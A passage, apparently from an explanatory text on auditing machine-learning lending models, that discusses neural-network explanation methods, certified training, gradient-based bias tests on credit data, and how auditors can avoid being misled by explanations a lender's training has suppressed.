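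Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use the word "reasons" differently, to describe how strongly the nodes inside a network support a statement such as "the image shows a 3". They compare each node's activity across a sample of inputs and can train the network to strengthen the links between nodes and statements, which they report also improves robustness and fairness. To test these links, they altered the 20 nodes in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit, which changed the prediction every time for nine of the ten digits. The method could help an auditor study a network's inner workings, but it does not show which of an applicant's features guarantee a decision.

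### Whether the training makes an audit easier

Training can make a model easier to audit by making it simpler. If none of the ReLU nodes can switch on or off within a perturbation set, the score is linear there, and a verifier can settle a claim about it without splitting the problem into cases. Wicker and colleagues' penalty favours such regions, and they found that training with it also led to certified predictions. Conversely, certified training for predictions made gradients more stable. On chest X-rays, it reduced the average width of the gradient ranges from 10.2 to 0.026, although their own method's ranges were about a hundred times narrower still.

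A test for hidden bias gives some evidence that the explanations also become more useful. Wicker and colleagues corrupted the training labels in the Adult and German credit data, giving some members of the majority group a positive label and the same proportion of the minority group a negative one. They measured the sensitive feature's share of the total gradient. As the bias increased, this share revealed it much more clearly in networks trained with their method than in the other networks. They attribute the difference to the local linearity of the networks trained with their method.

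However, the test compared different networks, so part of the difference could come from some of them relying more on the sensitive feature. The corrupted labels clearly increased a measure of unfairness between groups on the Adult data, but the trend was less clear on the German data. Wicker and colleagues say their method should supplement a full fairness evaluation, not replace it.

Training can also improve an explanation without removing the problem that an auditor is looking for. The step lender has a gradient penalty of 0 on every real applicant, and narrow-kernel LIME gives postcode a coefficient of 0. Before training, the same explanation would have revealed the role of postcode for applicants from listed postcodes, but it no longer does, even though postcode counts against them as much as before. A provider could do this deliberately to hide the problem, or by accident.

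An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the quantity that training minimised. If a lender has penalised the postcode gradient, the auditor can resubmit each application with the postcode flag switched, which would expose the step lender immediately. If the lender has used adversarial training, the auditor can run a verifier instead of repeating the attack used in training.

For models trained with masks, the most direct figure to request is the share of applicants whose decision provably stays the same whatever values the marked features take. In a test on just A and B, that share would be one half. The lender should calculate it on applications not used for training and report it alongside the model's accuracy.
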